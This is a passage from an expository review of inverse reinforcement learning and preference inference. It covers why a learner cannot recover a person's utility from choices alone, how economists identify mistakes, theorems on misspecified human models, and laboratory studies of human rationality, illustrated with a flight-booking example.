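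But a small difference in length can still matter. If each extra bit halves a pair's prior probability, a true pair that is 20 bits shorter than the indifferent one is about a million times as likely. Armstrong and Mindermann can conclude that a learner would favour the absurd pairs only if any pair people would accept as reasonable is much longer than the shortest one. They argue for this but state it only as a conjecture.

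Armstrong and Mindermann's argument starts from the detail of human biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable planner must contain all such facts. The policy determines what people pay, so one could object that it already contains them. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that the policy doesn't determine which part of each payment is the error. Identifying that part requires extra judgements, on which people and cultures differ. Their answer is plausible, but nobody has measured how many bits those judgements would take.

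Even without the conjecture, a preference for simplicity gives the wrong answer in the flight example if the real traveller is inattentive. It favours the attentive traveller because "notices everything, values an hour at 18 dollars" is a shorter description than "notices 60%, values an hour at 30 dollars".

Other measures of simplicity don't obviously do better. Armstrong and Mindermann show that counting a program's running time as well as its length still leaves the indifferent user among the simplest explanations. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three absurd pairs but allow mixtures, such as a user who is indifferent in half of all situations and rational in the rest.

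*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves a similar result for paired comparisons. It models the log-odds that a person picks option i over option j as

β(vᵢ − vⱼ) + η,

where v is the reward, β is the attention she pays to this pair and η is her default leaning. For any rewards and any levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the data exactly. If she has no defaults, what remains is the familiar ambiguity between β and the scale of utility, except that β can now differ from pair to pair. Her choices then show which option in each pair is better but not by how much, and neither a prior over rewards nor more comparisons of the same kind can settle the matter.

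Failing to identify the reward is less of a problem for prediction. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites work showing that a learner can still answer some questions about changed circumstances.

### Adding assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions about which rewards are likely, or about what counts as roughly rational behaviour. No observation can establish these assumptions. Several replies to their argument suggest where such assumptions might come from.

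A learner could assume that the user is nearly rational, at least in some settings. A weak version of this assumption, that the traveller tries to get what she wants and never overestimates the time saved, implies that w is at least 18 and rules out the indifferent and anti-rational explanations. If she also never loses more than 36 dollars by declining a flight that saves 3 hours, then 3w − 54 ≤ 36, so w is at most 30. To find w exactly, the learner would have to assume that she is fully attentive in some setting, perhaps when a travel agent reads the arrival times aloud. Each of these assumptions is normative, because a different planner would explain the same choices without it.

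Learned planners rely on similar assumptions or on tasks with known rewards. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) trains on behaviour whose rewards are known, but someone must first decide what those rewards are. If the trainers infer them from choices, they face the original problem again, and if they ask people, they must assume the answers are correct.

Another suggestion is to change the environment so that the bias changes. Suppose the website now displays total travel time in large type, and the traveller pays up to 30 dollars per hour saved instead of 18. The learner can now tell that the two pages affect her differently. If her time is worth the same on both, she gives time 60% as much weight on the old page as on the new one.

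This ratio still doesn't give w. She may be inattentive on the old page, giving time only 60% of its true weight, and give it full weight on the new one, so that w is 30. Or she may have weighed time correctly before, and the large type makes her overweight it by two thirds, so that w is 18. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem covers such experiments, because a full policy includes what she would do on every page. The experiment helps the learner infer w once the learner adds the normative assumption that the large type corrects her attention rather than distorting it.

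Real experiments have the same difficulty. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses one in which students valued a coffee mug. Those who had just received the mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while those who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Being told that you own the mug seems a poor reason to value it twice as much. But the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

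The learner could also ask the traveller what her time is worth. An answer of 30 dollars would be useful evidence, but answering is also behaviour, and for any reward and any answer, some planner would produce that answer from that reward. The learner has to assume that the traveller knows what she wants and says so. This is also a normative assumption, and it has known exceptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of the questions changed how people assessed their own values.

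Armstrong and Mindermann are more hopeful about learning from people's judgements of each other. People constantly judge that someone else has made a mistake, and these judgements often agree. Since the theorem applies to human observers as well, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share normative assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. A learner could collect such judgements and look for the assumptions behind them. It would still have to assume that the judges are right, and they don't always agree. In one study, American and Indian participants explained the same behaviours in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known problem about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

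Another possibility is to look inside the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who calls a bet in poker with a very strong hand. She may want Bob's money and judge his hand by the odds. Or she may want Bob to win, because she is attracted to him, and take his confidence as a sign that he holds even better cards. The two rewards are exact opposites here. If Alice were a program, someone could read her code to see whether she estimates the odds from the cards or from Bob's manner. But the reader would have to know what the variables stand for, and nobody has labelled the variables in a human brain.

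### How economists identify mistakes

Economists faced a version of this problem earlier, because they use choices to judge whether a policy makes people better off. In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007), Kőszegi and Rabin pointed out that even perfectly rational choices don't reveal welfare without further assumptions. For example, a person who enjoys sharing and a person who shares only to avoid guilt may both share whenever they can, even though the second would be happier if she never had the option.

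They still think mistakes can be studied. In their main example, a person who has just seen a fair coin land heads three times chooses between two bets on the next flip. One pays 85 dollars on heads and 120 on tails, and the other pays 120 on heads and 90 on tails. She picks the first, although it pays 2.50 dollars less on average. After three tails she makes the mirror-image choice, and if she has seen no flips she takes the bet that pays more on average. If her liking for money doesn't depend on coin flips, she must believe that a streak makes the other side more likely, which is the gambler's fallacy.

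If we know her error, we can interpret her other choices more easily. After three heads, she prefers a gamble that gives 4 apples on heads and 4 oranges on tails to one that gives 5 oranges on heads and 5 apples on tails. She expects tails, so she is giving up a piece of fruit for what she thinks is a better chance of oranges, which suggests that she probably prefers oranges. Her choice could instead mean that she enjoys betting on change. Kőszegi and Rabin reject this explanation because it is odd and helps explain little else, but they accept that choices can't refute it.

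The same method could help with the inattentive traveller. Suppose she would pay up to 54 dollars for a flight that saves 3 hours. If she bets money that it saves only 1.8 hours, she reveals a false belief, and dividing 54 by 1.8 gives a value of 30 dollars an hour. The learner must assume that she wants to win the bet and that she had the same belief when she booked. The second assumption is less plausible, since the bet may lead her to look up times she would otherwise have skipped.

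In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008), Kőszegi and Rabin describe a harder case. A pregnant woman predicts that she will give birth without an anaesthetic and would choose now to do so, but she asks for one during labour. She may have underestimated the pain, in which case her later choice is better for her, or she may have lacked self-control, in which case she would be better off if held to her earlier one. Her choices show that her prediction was wrong, but not which choice to respect. Kőszegi and Rabin suggest looking for other behaviour that would distinguish these explanations. That may identify the cause of the error, but calling one choice a failure of self-control still requires a judgement about what is good for her.

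In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) define welfare by choice, without a hidden reward. They count x as better than y if the person never chooses y when x is available. They ignore differences between choice situations that they think shouldn't matter to someone choosing on her behalf, such as the order of a list. The traveller pays up to 18 dollars per hour saved on one page and up to 30 on the other, so a faster flight that costs 15 dollars per hour saved is better for her than the slow one, and one that costs 35 is worse. At 22 dollars her choices conflict, and the criterion doesn't rank the two flights.

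Bernheim and Rangel then allow the analyst to drop suspect choices, meaning those made when the person misunderstood her options. They would use evidence other than choices to identify them. If a short quiz shows that the traveller didn't know the arrival times on the old page, the analyst can ignore what she chose there and rank the flight at 22 dollars an hour as better. They define a mistake as a suspect choice that the person's other choices contradict. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look only to the left before stepping into the road. The analyst doesn't need a theory of these visitors' deeper desires to conclude that they would rather have seen the approaching car.

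This is a good way to handle a known failure of attention, but the analyst must still make normative assumptions about which differences between situations matter and which choices are suspect. Asking the traveller which page to trust doesn't remove the need for these assumptions, because her answer is just another choice. And if she overlooks part of the travel time on every page, all her choices are suspect. Bernheim and Rangel would then use the choices of similar people with sound judgement instead, which assumes that those people want what she wants.

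### Whether a consistent utility exists

All these proposals are meant to produce a consistent ranking by removing errors. Infante and colleagues call this preference purification and doubt that the preferences left will always be consistent. They argue that the approach assumes a person is an inner rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that psychology gives no reason to believe such an agent exists.

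Their main thought experiment concerns Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. They then imagine that Joe has perfect attention, complete information, unlimited intelligence and complete self-control. He knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and what it would do to his health. If those facts don't determine which option is better for him, he can still follow his inclination towards whichever is at the front without breaking any rule of reasoning. In that case, removing his errors doesn't give him a single preference between cake and fruit.

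Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are clear. When energy suppliers sell the same product under complicated tariffs, a customer who picks a more expensive one has made a mistake, because everyone can agree that paying less for the same thing is better. A traveller who misreads the hours saved makes a similar mistake, and an assistant can correct her arithmetic. But if she reads every number correctly on both pages, and the large type just makes a long journey feel worse, there may be no correct w for the learner to find, because neither 18 nor 30 dollars is her true value.

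Defenders of purification reply that it doesn't need an inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. Purified preferences can then be a coherent standard for judging her choices even if they don't already exist in her mind. This answers the psychological objection, but several coherent standards may fit the same person, so the learner still needs a reason to pick one.

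A post on the LSE website is more permissive, arguing that inconsistent choices need not include a mistake. People's basic desires, such as for health and good food, are often vague, and there may be several acceptable ways to trade them off. The analyst should therefore presume that each choice is acceptable unless there is a specific reason to reject it, such as a false belief. By this standard, the quiz about arrival times gives an assistant grounds to overrule the traveller's old choices, but the effect of large type alone does not.

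Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026) find in *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices* that economists still have no agreed method for doing this. They argue that theorists should state the values behind the method they use, because a definition of welfare fixed in advance may conflict with respect for a person's own judgement. They propose a standard called consumer autonomy, which weakens the principle that consumers' choices always count and is meant to leave room for correcting errors. On their view, a designer who tells an assistant that the traveller notices 60% of her travel time would also have to say why full attention is the right standard for her.

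## How far a wrong model of the user distorts the inferred utility

Any assumption about the user's errors will be at least slightly wrong, because nobody has a complete account of how people choose. If small errors in the behavioural model caused only small errors in the inferred utility, the estimates would still be usable, and better psychology would steadily improve them. Researchers have proved some theorems that support this hope and others that undermine it.

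The Boltzmann model already gives cause for both. If a user picks the faster of two flights with probability p, the learner infers that it is worth

(1/β) × log(p/(1 − p))

more to her than the slower one. With β = 0.05 per dollar, this is 138 dollars when p is 0.999 and 184 dollars when p is 0.9999. Fewer than one choice in a thousand has changed, but the estimate has moved by 2.3/β, or 46 dollars. The same change in probability moves the estimate by only 7 cents if p starts at 0.5.

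The estimate therefore depends heavily on how the model explains very rare choices. Suppose the user hits the wrong button once in a thousand bookings, whatever the fares. A learner whose model leaves out such mistakes will infer that no flight is worth more than 138 dollars extra to her, even if some are worth 300.

This often does no harm, since an assistant would book the faster flight at either figure. The trouble starts when the learner uses the figure in another comparison. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, give an example with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the odds of preferring A to C are the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. Two learners train on the same data. One gives A a probability of 0.9999 against B, the other gives it 0.9801, and both give B a probability of 0.02 against C. The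 first learner then predicts that people choose A over C 99.5% of the time, and the second predicts 50%. (The paper prints 0.96 for the first figure, but its own formula gives 0.995.)

### A tiny bias with a large effect

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask whether the error in the inferred reward shrinks as the behavioural model improves. They measure the model's error by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(true probability / assumed probability) over the user's actual choices and is zero when the model is exactly right. They measure the reward's error by the squared distance between the true parameters θ* and the inferred parameters.

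Their first result is that a small error in the learner's model of the user can lead to a large error in the inferred utility. For any learner, any finite record of choices from a continuous range, and any small number ε, there is a user whose behaviour stays within ε of the learner's model in every state and for every reward, and whose most likely choices are exactly those on record. Yet the learner's squared error in inferring her utility parameters is more than half the largest that the range of parameters allows.

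Suppose a user is asked for the most she would pay to save three hours, and she types 54.17 dollars. An ordinary learner infers that an hour is worth about 18 dollars to her. But suppose her time is actually worth 60 dollars an hour, and she behaves as the learner expects except that she has an intense liking for amounts in a tiny interval around 54.17. The interval is so narrow that this liking hardly ever affects what she types, so the KL divergence between her behavior and the learner's model is tiny. Yet she is far more likely to give an answer inside the interval than the model predicts. Someone who knew about her quirk would infer from the answer 54.17 that her time is worth 60 dollars an hour.

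Hong and colleagues rightly consider this unlikely in practice, because the construction places the quirk exactly where the data already lie. If the same user gave a hundred new answers, almost none would fall in the interval, and the ordinary learner would soon arrive at about 60 dollars.

### When the error stays in proportion

Their second result is a guarantee for better-behaved models. It requires strong log-concavity, which means that the log-probability of every choice, drawn as a curve over the reward parameters, bends downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. Then

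expected squared error ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence.

With unlimited data, we can derive the bound from the learner's model alone. Let L(θ) be the average negative log-likelihood of the user's choices under that model. The learner picks the θ that minimizes L. Since L has curvature of at least c, L(θ*) exceeds the minimum by at least c/2 times the squared error. L(θ) is also the KL divergence at θ plus a constant, and a KL divergence is never negative, so L(θ*) exceeds the minimum by at most the KL divergence at θ*. The squared error is therefore at most 2/c times the KL divergence at θ*.

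In the flight example, suppose the user's time is worth 30 dollars an hour but she overlooks a tenth of the time a flight saves. She considers many offers to save 3 hours for 90 dollars. The learner's Boltzmann model predicts that a user with w = 30 accepts half of them. She accepts only 39%, so the learner estimates w at 27. The KL divergence between the predicted and actual choices is 0.025, and the bound limits the error to 3.04 dollars, just above the actual error of 3 dollars.

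If the same offer costs 10 dollars, the model predicts that she accepts 98.2% of the time, and she actually accepts 97.2%. The KL divergence between her behaviour and the model is now only a tenth as large, but the learner still estimates w at 27. The bound allows this because c is proportional to p(1 − p), so it shrinks as choices become one-sided, as in the opening calculation. The guarantee is therefore weakest for choices the user almost always makes the same way.

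Log-concavity can also fail outright. Hong and colleagues describe a 3 × 3 grid in which moving up is the best action if a reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. A user who moves up could have a parameter in either range, and a small error in the learner's model of the user could change which range it infers.

They also bounded the KL divergence for two particular biases. If the user discounts the future by γ* and the learner assumes γ̃, the divergence is at most

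2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)).

This bound grows linearly with the error in the user model, but the multiplier can be very large. With five actions, rewards of up to 3 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the bound is 500, which is too large to rule out any reward in the paper's experiments.

### Testing the guarantee

The experiments by Hong and colleagues are more encouraging than that figure. In three 8 × 4 grids, a simulated user could head for a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer point worth 1. The learner had to infer only the distant goal's value, from 64 candidates between 1 and 4. Moves went astray 30% of the time. Some users underestimated this risk, and others discounted the future too heavily. In both cases, when the user's behaviour diverged only slightly from the learner's model, the error in the inferred value was also small.

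The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, where the learner had to infer the landing pad's position from 10,000 observations at a time. The simulated users either misjudged the engines' power or had not finished learning the game.

For the test with real people, Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate recordings of ten players. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The learner's model mixed near-optimal play with the imitation, and the inferred position grew steadily more accurate as the share of imitation increased.

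This is evidence that small errors in the model need not be disastrous. But each test had only one unknown number, so the learner had few ways to go wrong. The mixture also moved in a straight line towards the correct model, whereas a psychologist improving a model of the user may correct one bias and leave another in place. Chan and colleagues used larger families of rewards and found that assuming the wrong kind of user error often left the learner with a worse estimate than its prior.

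### Which errors each standard model tolerates

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) assumed that the learner has unlimited data, and so knows the user's whole policy. They asked which wrong models of the user would still let it infer an acceptable reward, and used two standards for "acceptable". The weaker standard requires only that the inferred reward have the same optimal policies as the true one. The stronger requires it to rank all policies in the same order, so it can differ from the true reward only by the three changes described earlier: positive scaling, potential shaping and redistribution among an action's outcomes.

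The three behavioural models compared were optimality, the Boltzmann model and maximum causal entropy. In the third, a relative of Ziebart and colleagues' method, the user maximizes her reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably.

| Learner's model | Errors that leave the optimal policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None, and the ranking is uncertain even if the model is correct |
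| Boltzmann | Any, if the user sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | A wrong β only |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, with no simple description | A wrong weight on unpredictability only |

The Boltzmann model is the most robust to errors about how the user chooses. Suppose a user picks the best of three flights 40% of the time, the next 35% and the worst 25%, for reasons unrelated to the Boltzmann formula. A learner that assumes the formula still identifies the best flight. *Supervised Reward Inference* summarizes this work as showing that a wrong behavioural model almost always leads to a wrong reward, which is too strong if we only need the best policy.

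However, a systematic bias is often outside this safe region. If the flight buyer refuses the 60-dollar flight more often than she takes it, the learner concludes that refusing is best. The learner can also tolerate a wrong β only if it knows the whole policy and can compensate by rescaling every reward. It can't rescale in the flight example, because money fixes the scale. Ghosal and colleagues found that when the learner has only a handful of choices, too high a β can make the inferred utility much less accurate.

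### A wrong discount factor

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor, or to wrong beliefs about where actions lead, under either standard. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct reward, however small the error. Skalse and Abate had supposed in 2023 that it would.

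Their explanation uses an environment with three states, which we can describe as a trip. A traveller can fly directly to her destination, which is worth 10 to her, or spend a day in a city on the way. The first leg of the longer trip is worth 2 and the second 8. Her discount factor is 0.90 per day, so the longer trip is worth 2 + 0.90 × 8 = 9.2 and she prefers to fly directly.

The learner knows β and has seen enough of her choices to work out that the longer trip is worth 0.8 less than the direct flight. It also knows that the direct flight is worth 10. But it assumes a discount factor of 0.91, so it looks for values a and b of the two legs that satisfy

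a + 0.91b = 9.2.

| Inferred first leg | Inferred second leg | Longer trip at 0.91 | Longer trip at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.92 | 8 | 9.2 | 9.12 |
| 28.3 | −21 | 9.2 | 9.4 |
| 100.2 | −100 | 9.2 | 10.2 |

All three rows fit her behaviour equally well. In the last row, she loves the first leg and hates the second. At her real discount factor, this reward makes the longer trip better than the direct flight, the reverse of what she wants. If the discount factors differed by 0.001 instead of 0.01, the learner could make the same mistake with values ten times as large.

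An assistant that also planned with the wrong factor of 0.91 would still book the direct flight, because the two errors would cancel. The errors cause harm when someone later corrects the discount factor or applies the reward where waiting times differ.

A learner can also infer the wrong utility if it has wrong beliefs about the effects of actions. Skalse and Abate describe a grid where the ground may be slippery, so that a step to the right can also land on the square above or below the intended one. One reward gives 1 for any rightward movement. Another could give −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal move. On slippery ground, where the three outcomes are equally likely, both rewards average 1. On firm ground, the first favours stepping right and the second favours avoiding it. A learner that is wrong about the ground can therefore infer the opposite of what the user wants.

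### How to measure the distance between two rewards

To judge how bad such errors are, we need to measure how different two rewards are. Hong and colleagues used the ordinary distance between parameters. Skalse and Abate object that this distance is large between a reward and the same reward multiplied by 1,000, which rank all policies identically, and small between a very small reward and its negative, which rank them in opposite orders.

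They use a STARC distance instead, which Skalse and colleagues introduced in 2023. To compute it, they replace each reward with the shortest reward that differs from it only by potential shaping and redistribution, where length is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. They then rescale each replacement to length 1. The distance is half the ordinary distance between the two rescaled rewards. It is 0 when the original rewards rank all policies identically, 1 when the rankings are opposite, and about 0.71 when the rescaled rewards are at right angles, as they roughly are for unrelated rewards.

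In a single choice, this means subtracting the average utility of the options and rescaling. Suppose the flight buyer can take a slow flight, pay 66 dollars to save 3 hours, or pay 130 dollars to save 5 hours. The table compares some inferred values of w with the true value of 30.

| Inferred w | Value of saving 3 hours | Value of saving 5 hours | STARC distance from the truth | Her loss if an assistant books the apparent best |
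|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 24 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 29 | 21 | 15 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 25 | 9 | −5 | 0.59 | 0 |
| 20 | −6 | −30 | 0.87 | 24 dollars |

An estimate of 25 is far from the truth by this measure but costs her nothing. It would cost her 20 dollars if the 66-dollar flight sold out, because the assistant would then choose the slow flight over the 130-dollar one. The STARC distance covers such cases. Up to constant factors, it bounds from above and below the worst loss from switching between any two policies that the inferred reward ranks in the wrong order or treats as equal. The loss is measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst possible totals.

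Skalse and Abate used this distance to prove that a learner with either the wrong discount factor or the wrong model of the environment can't be guaranteed to infer a reward less than 0.5 away from the true one. A learner could guarantee a distance of at most 0.5 without observing the user, by always choosing the zero reward. The rescaling leaves this reward at zero, which is never more than 0.5 away from the true one.

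They also proved that no continuous behavioural model is robust to small changes in the observed policy. For any such model, including the Boltzmann model, two rewards with almost opposite rankings can produce almost identical behaviour. For example, a Boltzmann user with β = 0.05 picks a flight 50.0125% of the time if it is better than the alternative by a cent, and 49.9875% of the time if it is worse by a cent. An error of 0.025 percentage points in the observed frequency is therefore enough to reverse the inferred ranking.

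That mistake costs her a cent. It looks severe only because the distance rescales every reward to the same length, so a choice with a cent at stake counts as much as one with a thousand dollars. Skalse and Abate accept that very small rewards are not much of a worry by themselves, but they point out that requiring all rewards to have some minimum length doesn't remove the problem, because potential shaping can lengthen a reward without affecting behaviour. This is a good reason to distrust guarantees stated in terms of distance, but it doesn't show that a user would lose much in the environment where the learner watched her.

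### Mistaking the options the user had

A learner can also be wrong about what the user was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because she didn't notice the cheaper, larger bag beside them. A robot that assumes she saw both bags infers that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

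One study simulated this kind of mistake in four 20 × 20 grids. The user chose the best path from her real options, while the learner interpreted her choice using a different list of options. The study ran 24 trials for each kind of mismatch and measured how much worse the learner did than if it had known the right list. A negative number means the learner did better with the wrong list.

| Learner's list compared with the user's options | Which of them contain the best option | Average regret | Largest regret |
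|---|---|---|---|
| Too short | Both | 0.04 | – |
| Too long | Both | −0.04 | – |
| Partly overlapping | Both | −0.001 | 1.17 |
| Too long | Only the learner's list | 0.23 | 1.64 |
| Partly overlapping | Only the learner's list | 2.06 | 24.7 |

The median regret was zero for every kind of mismatch, so most mistakes about the options did not matter. Freedman and colleagues proved that the average regret is zero if the user would make the same choice from either list and each pair of lists is equally likely to occur in either order. Swapping the lists turns any harm into an equal benefit, so the first two averages in the table are equal in size and opposite in sign.

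The last row is much worse because the learner can infer the opposite of the truth. Suppose the flight buyer's screen shows an 8-hour flight for 300 dollars and a 9-hour flight for 320. She sensibly picks the first. The learner thinks she chose among the 8-hour flight, a 7-hour flight for 200 dollars and a 6-hour flight for 250. Her flight is the slowest and most expensive on the learner's list, so the learner concludes that she likes long flights and high fares.

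If the learner's list had also included the 9-hour flight, her choice would have beaten at least one option on it. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest that designers err on the side of a long list. That would make the worst reversals less likely, but it wouldn't have helped with the peanuts, where the learner's list was already too long. Freedman and colleagues drew most of their lists at random. In their one test of a realistic bias, the user considered only paths that ended at the goal, although a path that never reached it would have avoided more lava. This omission led to a regret of 0.67.

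### Why the theorems disagree

The alarming theorems allow the learner to settle on any reward that fits the data. In the trip example, the ranking reverses only if the learner infers that the second leg is worth less than −80. Suppose every leg is worth between −20 and 20, and the learner is restricted to that range. The longer trip is then worth at most 9.4 at the true discount factor, and the direct flight still wins. In general, the wrong factor can distort the comparison by at most 20 times the error in the factor, so an error of 0.01 can leave her at most 0.2 worse off. Hong and colleagues found a similar proportional limit, for a similar reason. Their learners searched over a single number, so they could not fit the data with extreme rewards such as a strong liking for first legs combined with a strong dislike of second ones.

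Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the rewards may soften their results. If only one move in the environment carries any reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policy is best. They warn that the restricted set must still contain the true reward, which is hard to ensure. A learner that caps the reward for each leg at 20 will misjudge a traveller who values a night in the stopover city at 50 because her parents live there. The reassuring results therefore depend on knowledge about the user that didn't come from her choices.

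The data also won't show that the behavioural model is wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions (2025)* points out that a reward fitted under a wrong model is still well defined but may not be the agent's real reward. More observations then make the learner more confident in the wrong answer, as they did with the inconsistent estimators for noisy records.

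### Taking the reward somewhere new

Both sides agree that the danger grows when the learner uses the inferred reward in a new environment. Hong and colleagues measured the distance between rewards instead of loss because some environments magnify small differences between rewards without limit. Skalse and Abate's results about changed environments, like the example of the unreliable connecting flight, apply even if the learner's model of the user is perfect.

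In the trip example, a learner that uses the correct factor of 0.90 can still misjudge the trip's value when the wait gets longer. It could believe that the first leg is worth 99.2 and the second −100, since those values give a total of 99.2 − 90 = 9.2. If the airline then extends the stopover to two days, the second leg counts for only 0.81 of its value, and the learner would value the longer trip at 18.2 when its true value is 8.48.

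*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids (2025)* gives an example in which, whatever policy the learner adopts in the new environment, some reward that fits the old behaviour makes the loss arbitrarily large. The worst-case loss can then help the learner choose a policy only if it limits the size of the rewards it considers.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) describes a learner that observes the user in several environments. After trying each in turn, it picks the one where her next demonstration should reveal most about her reward. In experiments, it inferred equally transferable rewards from as little as a fifth of the demonstrations that other methods needed.

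They also analysed what happens when the learner's model of the user is slightly wrong. Suppose that in every environment she acts exactly as the model predicts for some slightly wrong reward. The loss from using the inferred reward then has two parts, up to constant factors. One part shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The other is the user's own suboptimality, the most she loses in any of the environments by acting on the slightly wrong reward, and no amount of data removes it. With enough demonstrations, the inferred reward therefore serves her about as well as her own choices do. If the only mistake is a wrong β, the lasting part grows with the square of the relative error, so an error of 20% causes four times as much lasting loss as one of 10%.

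This conclusion is much milder than Skalse and Abate's, but it covers fewer mistakes. The learner must know the dynamics of each environment, and a single nearby reward must explain the user's behaviour in all of them. With the settings used in the paper's experiments, where the reward's weights can have a length of up to 1, the proof requires the two rewards to be within about 0.000005 of each other along the directions that the demonstrations can reveal. The true limit is probably less strict, since such proofs tend to use very conservative constants. But a traveller who ignores layovers altogether is far outside the range the theorem covers.

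## What studies of real people show

How much the theory helps an assistant depends on how people actually err. In a laboratory, the experimenter chooses the options and often the reward, so mistakes are easy to see. In the field, people spend their own time and money, but nobody knows their true utility, so researchers usually compare what people do with what they say they want.

### How consistent people's choices are

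Economists can test whether a person's choices are consistent without knowing what she values. If she picks A when she could have afforded B, she reveals that she likes A at least as much as B. Her choices conflict if she later picks B when A would have cost her less. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference rules out such conflicts, including those that involve a chain of choices. Afriat proved in 1967 that if someone's choices from budgets satisfy the axiom, some increasing utility function makes all of them optimal. The test assumes that more is better and that tastes stay fixed, and if either assumption were dropped, any set of choices would pass.

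Afriat's efficiency index, from 1972, measures how far a person's choices are from being consistent with maximizing a utility function. Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, used it in an experiment where people divided points between a blue account and a red one. The computer then picked one account at random, with equal chances, and the points in it counted towards the person's pay.

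In one round, a woman's budget might buy 100 blue points, 50 red points, or any mixture in between, and she chooses bundle A, with 20 blue and 40 red. In another round, her budget buys 50 blue or 100 red, or a mixture, and she chooses bundle B, with 45 blue and 10 red.

| Round | Cost of A, share of budget | Cost of B, share of budget | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 65% | A |
| 2 | 80% | 100% | B |

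If A is better for her, she made her mistake in round 2, where she wasted 20% of her budget because she could have had A for the other 80%. If B is better, she made it in round 1 and wasted 35%. The index uses the smaller waste, so her score is 0.8. A score of 1 would mean that her choices never conflicted. Like the smallest δ that explains every choice, the 20% is a lower bound, so her worst mistake may have wasted much more.

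The experiment took place online, with 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent Dutch-speaking households in the Netherlands. Each made 25 choices. Their average score was 0.881, compared with 0.659 for simulated people who chose at random. Choi and colleagues report that 23% of participants had no conflicts. About 45% scored above 0.95, a common threshold for calling someone a utility maximizer.

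Students and staff at Berkeley had done better in an earlier laboratory version, averaging 0.954 over 50 choices. Within the Dutch panel, older people scored 5.1 percentage points lower than younger ones, and people with low incomes scored 3.3 points lower than those with high incomes. A learner that assumes the same error for everyone will therefore fit some groups worse than others.

Choi and colleagues also found that the scores predicted wealth. Among 517 households, those in which the person managing the money scored one standard deviation higher had about 18% more wealth, after adjusting for income, education and occupation. Adjusting for income from earlier years as well hardly changed the estimate. This suggests that the score measures a skill people use in everyday life, though wealthier people may have had more practice with financial decisions.

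However, a high score does not mean that someone chose well. Someone who puts every point in the blue account, whatever the exchange rate, scores a perfect 1, even though the red account often offers more points at the same odds. To detect such errors, Choi and colleagues added a copy of each person's choices with the colours swapped, which should make no difference to someone who cares only about the money. The average score fell from 0.881 to 0.733. A flight buyer who always ignores layovers would also pass the ordinary test, so the index can miss the systematic biases that most mislead a learner.

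### Risky choices with a robot

In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) tested whether a better model of human error makes a robot more useful. They compared the Boltzmann model with one based on cumulative prospect theory, an account of risky choice from behavioural economics. In this theory, people value a gain of R at R^α, with α between 0 and 1, so doubling a gain less than doubles its appeal. Losses can count for more than gains of the same size, and people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. The second model applies the Boltzmann formula to these distorted values.

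In an online survey, 30 people imagined driving a rental car towards a yellow light. Stopping would make them late and incur a fine, while running a red light would cost 500 dollars. When the light had only a 5% chance of turning red, accelerating was the better choice on average, but most people stopped. The Boltzmann model cannot predict this, because with two options it never gives the worse one a probability above 50%. The risk-aware model fitted these answers much better. When the light had a 95% chance of turning red, stopping was the right choice, and the two models did equally well.

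How often people made mistakes depended on how close the options' expected rewards were. When the rewards were far apart, people picked the better option 93% of the time, which supports the Boltzmann model's assumption that large mistakes are rare.

In the second task, a person and a robot arm stacked cups into a tower. A stable tower earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 if it stood, but it collapsed 80% of the time, so it averaged 21 points. Most of the 50 online participants preferred the stable tower. Prospect theory can explain this even without distorted probabilities. If the exponent α is 0.8, then 20 points feel like 11.0, and a one-in-five chance of 105 points feels like 8.3.

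Kwon and colleagues then tested ten people in the laboratory, and they built the stable tower in 75% of trials. A robot that used the Boltzmann model predicted that they would build the unstable tower, and it often reached for the cup that the person wanted. With the risk-aware model, people finished sooner and the robot's arm travelled a shorter distance. The sample is small, but this is direct evidence that a better model of people can make a robot more helpful.

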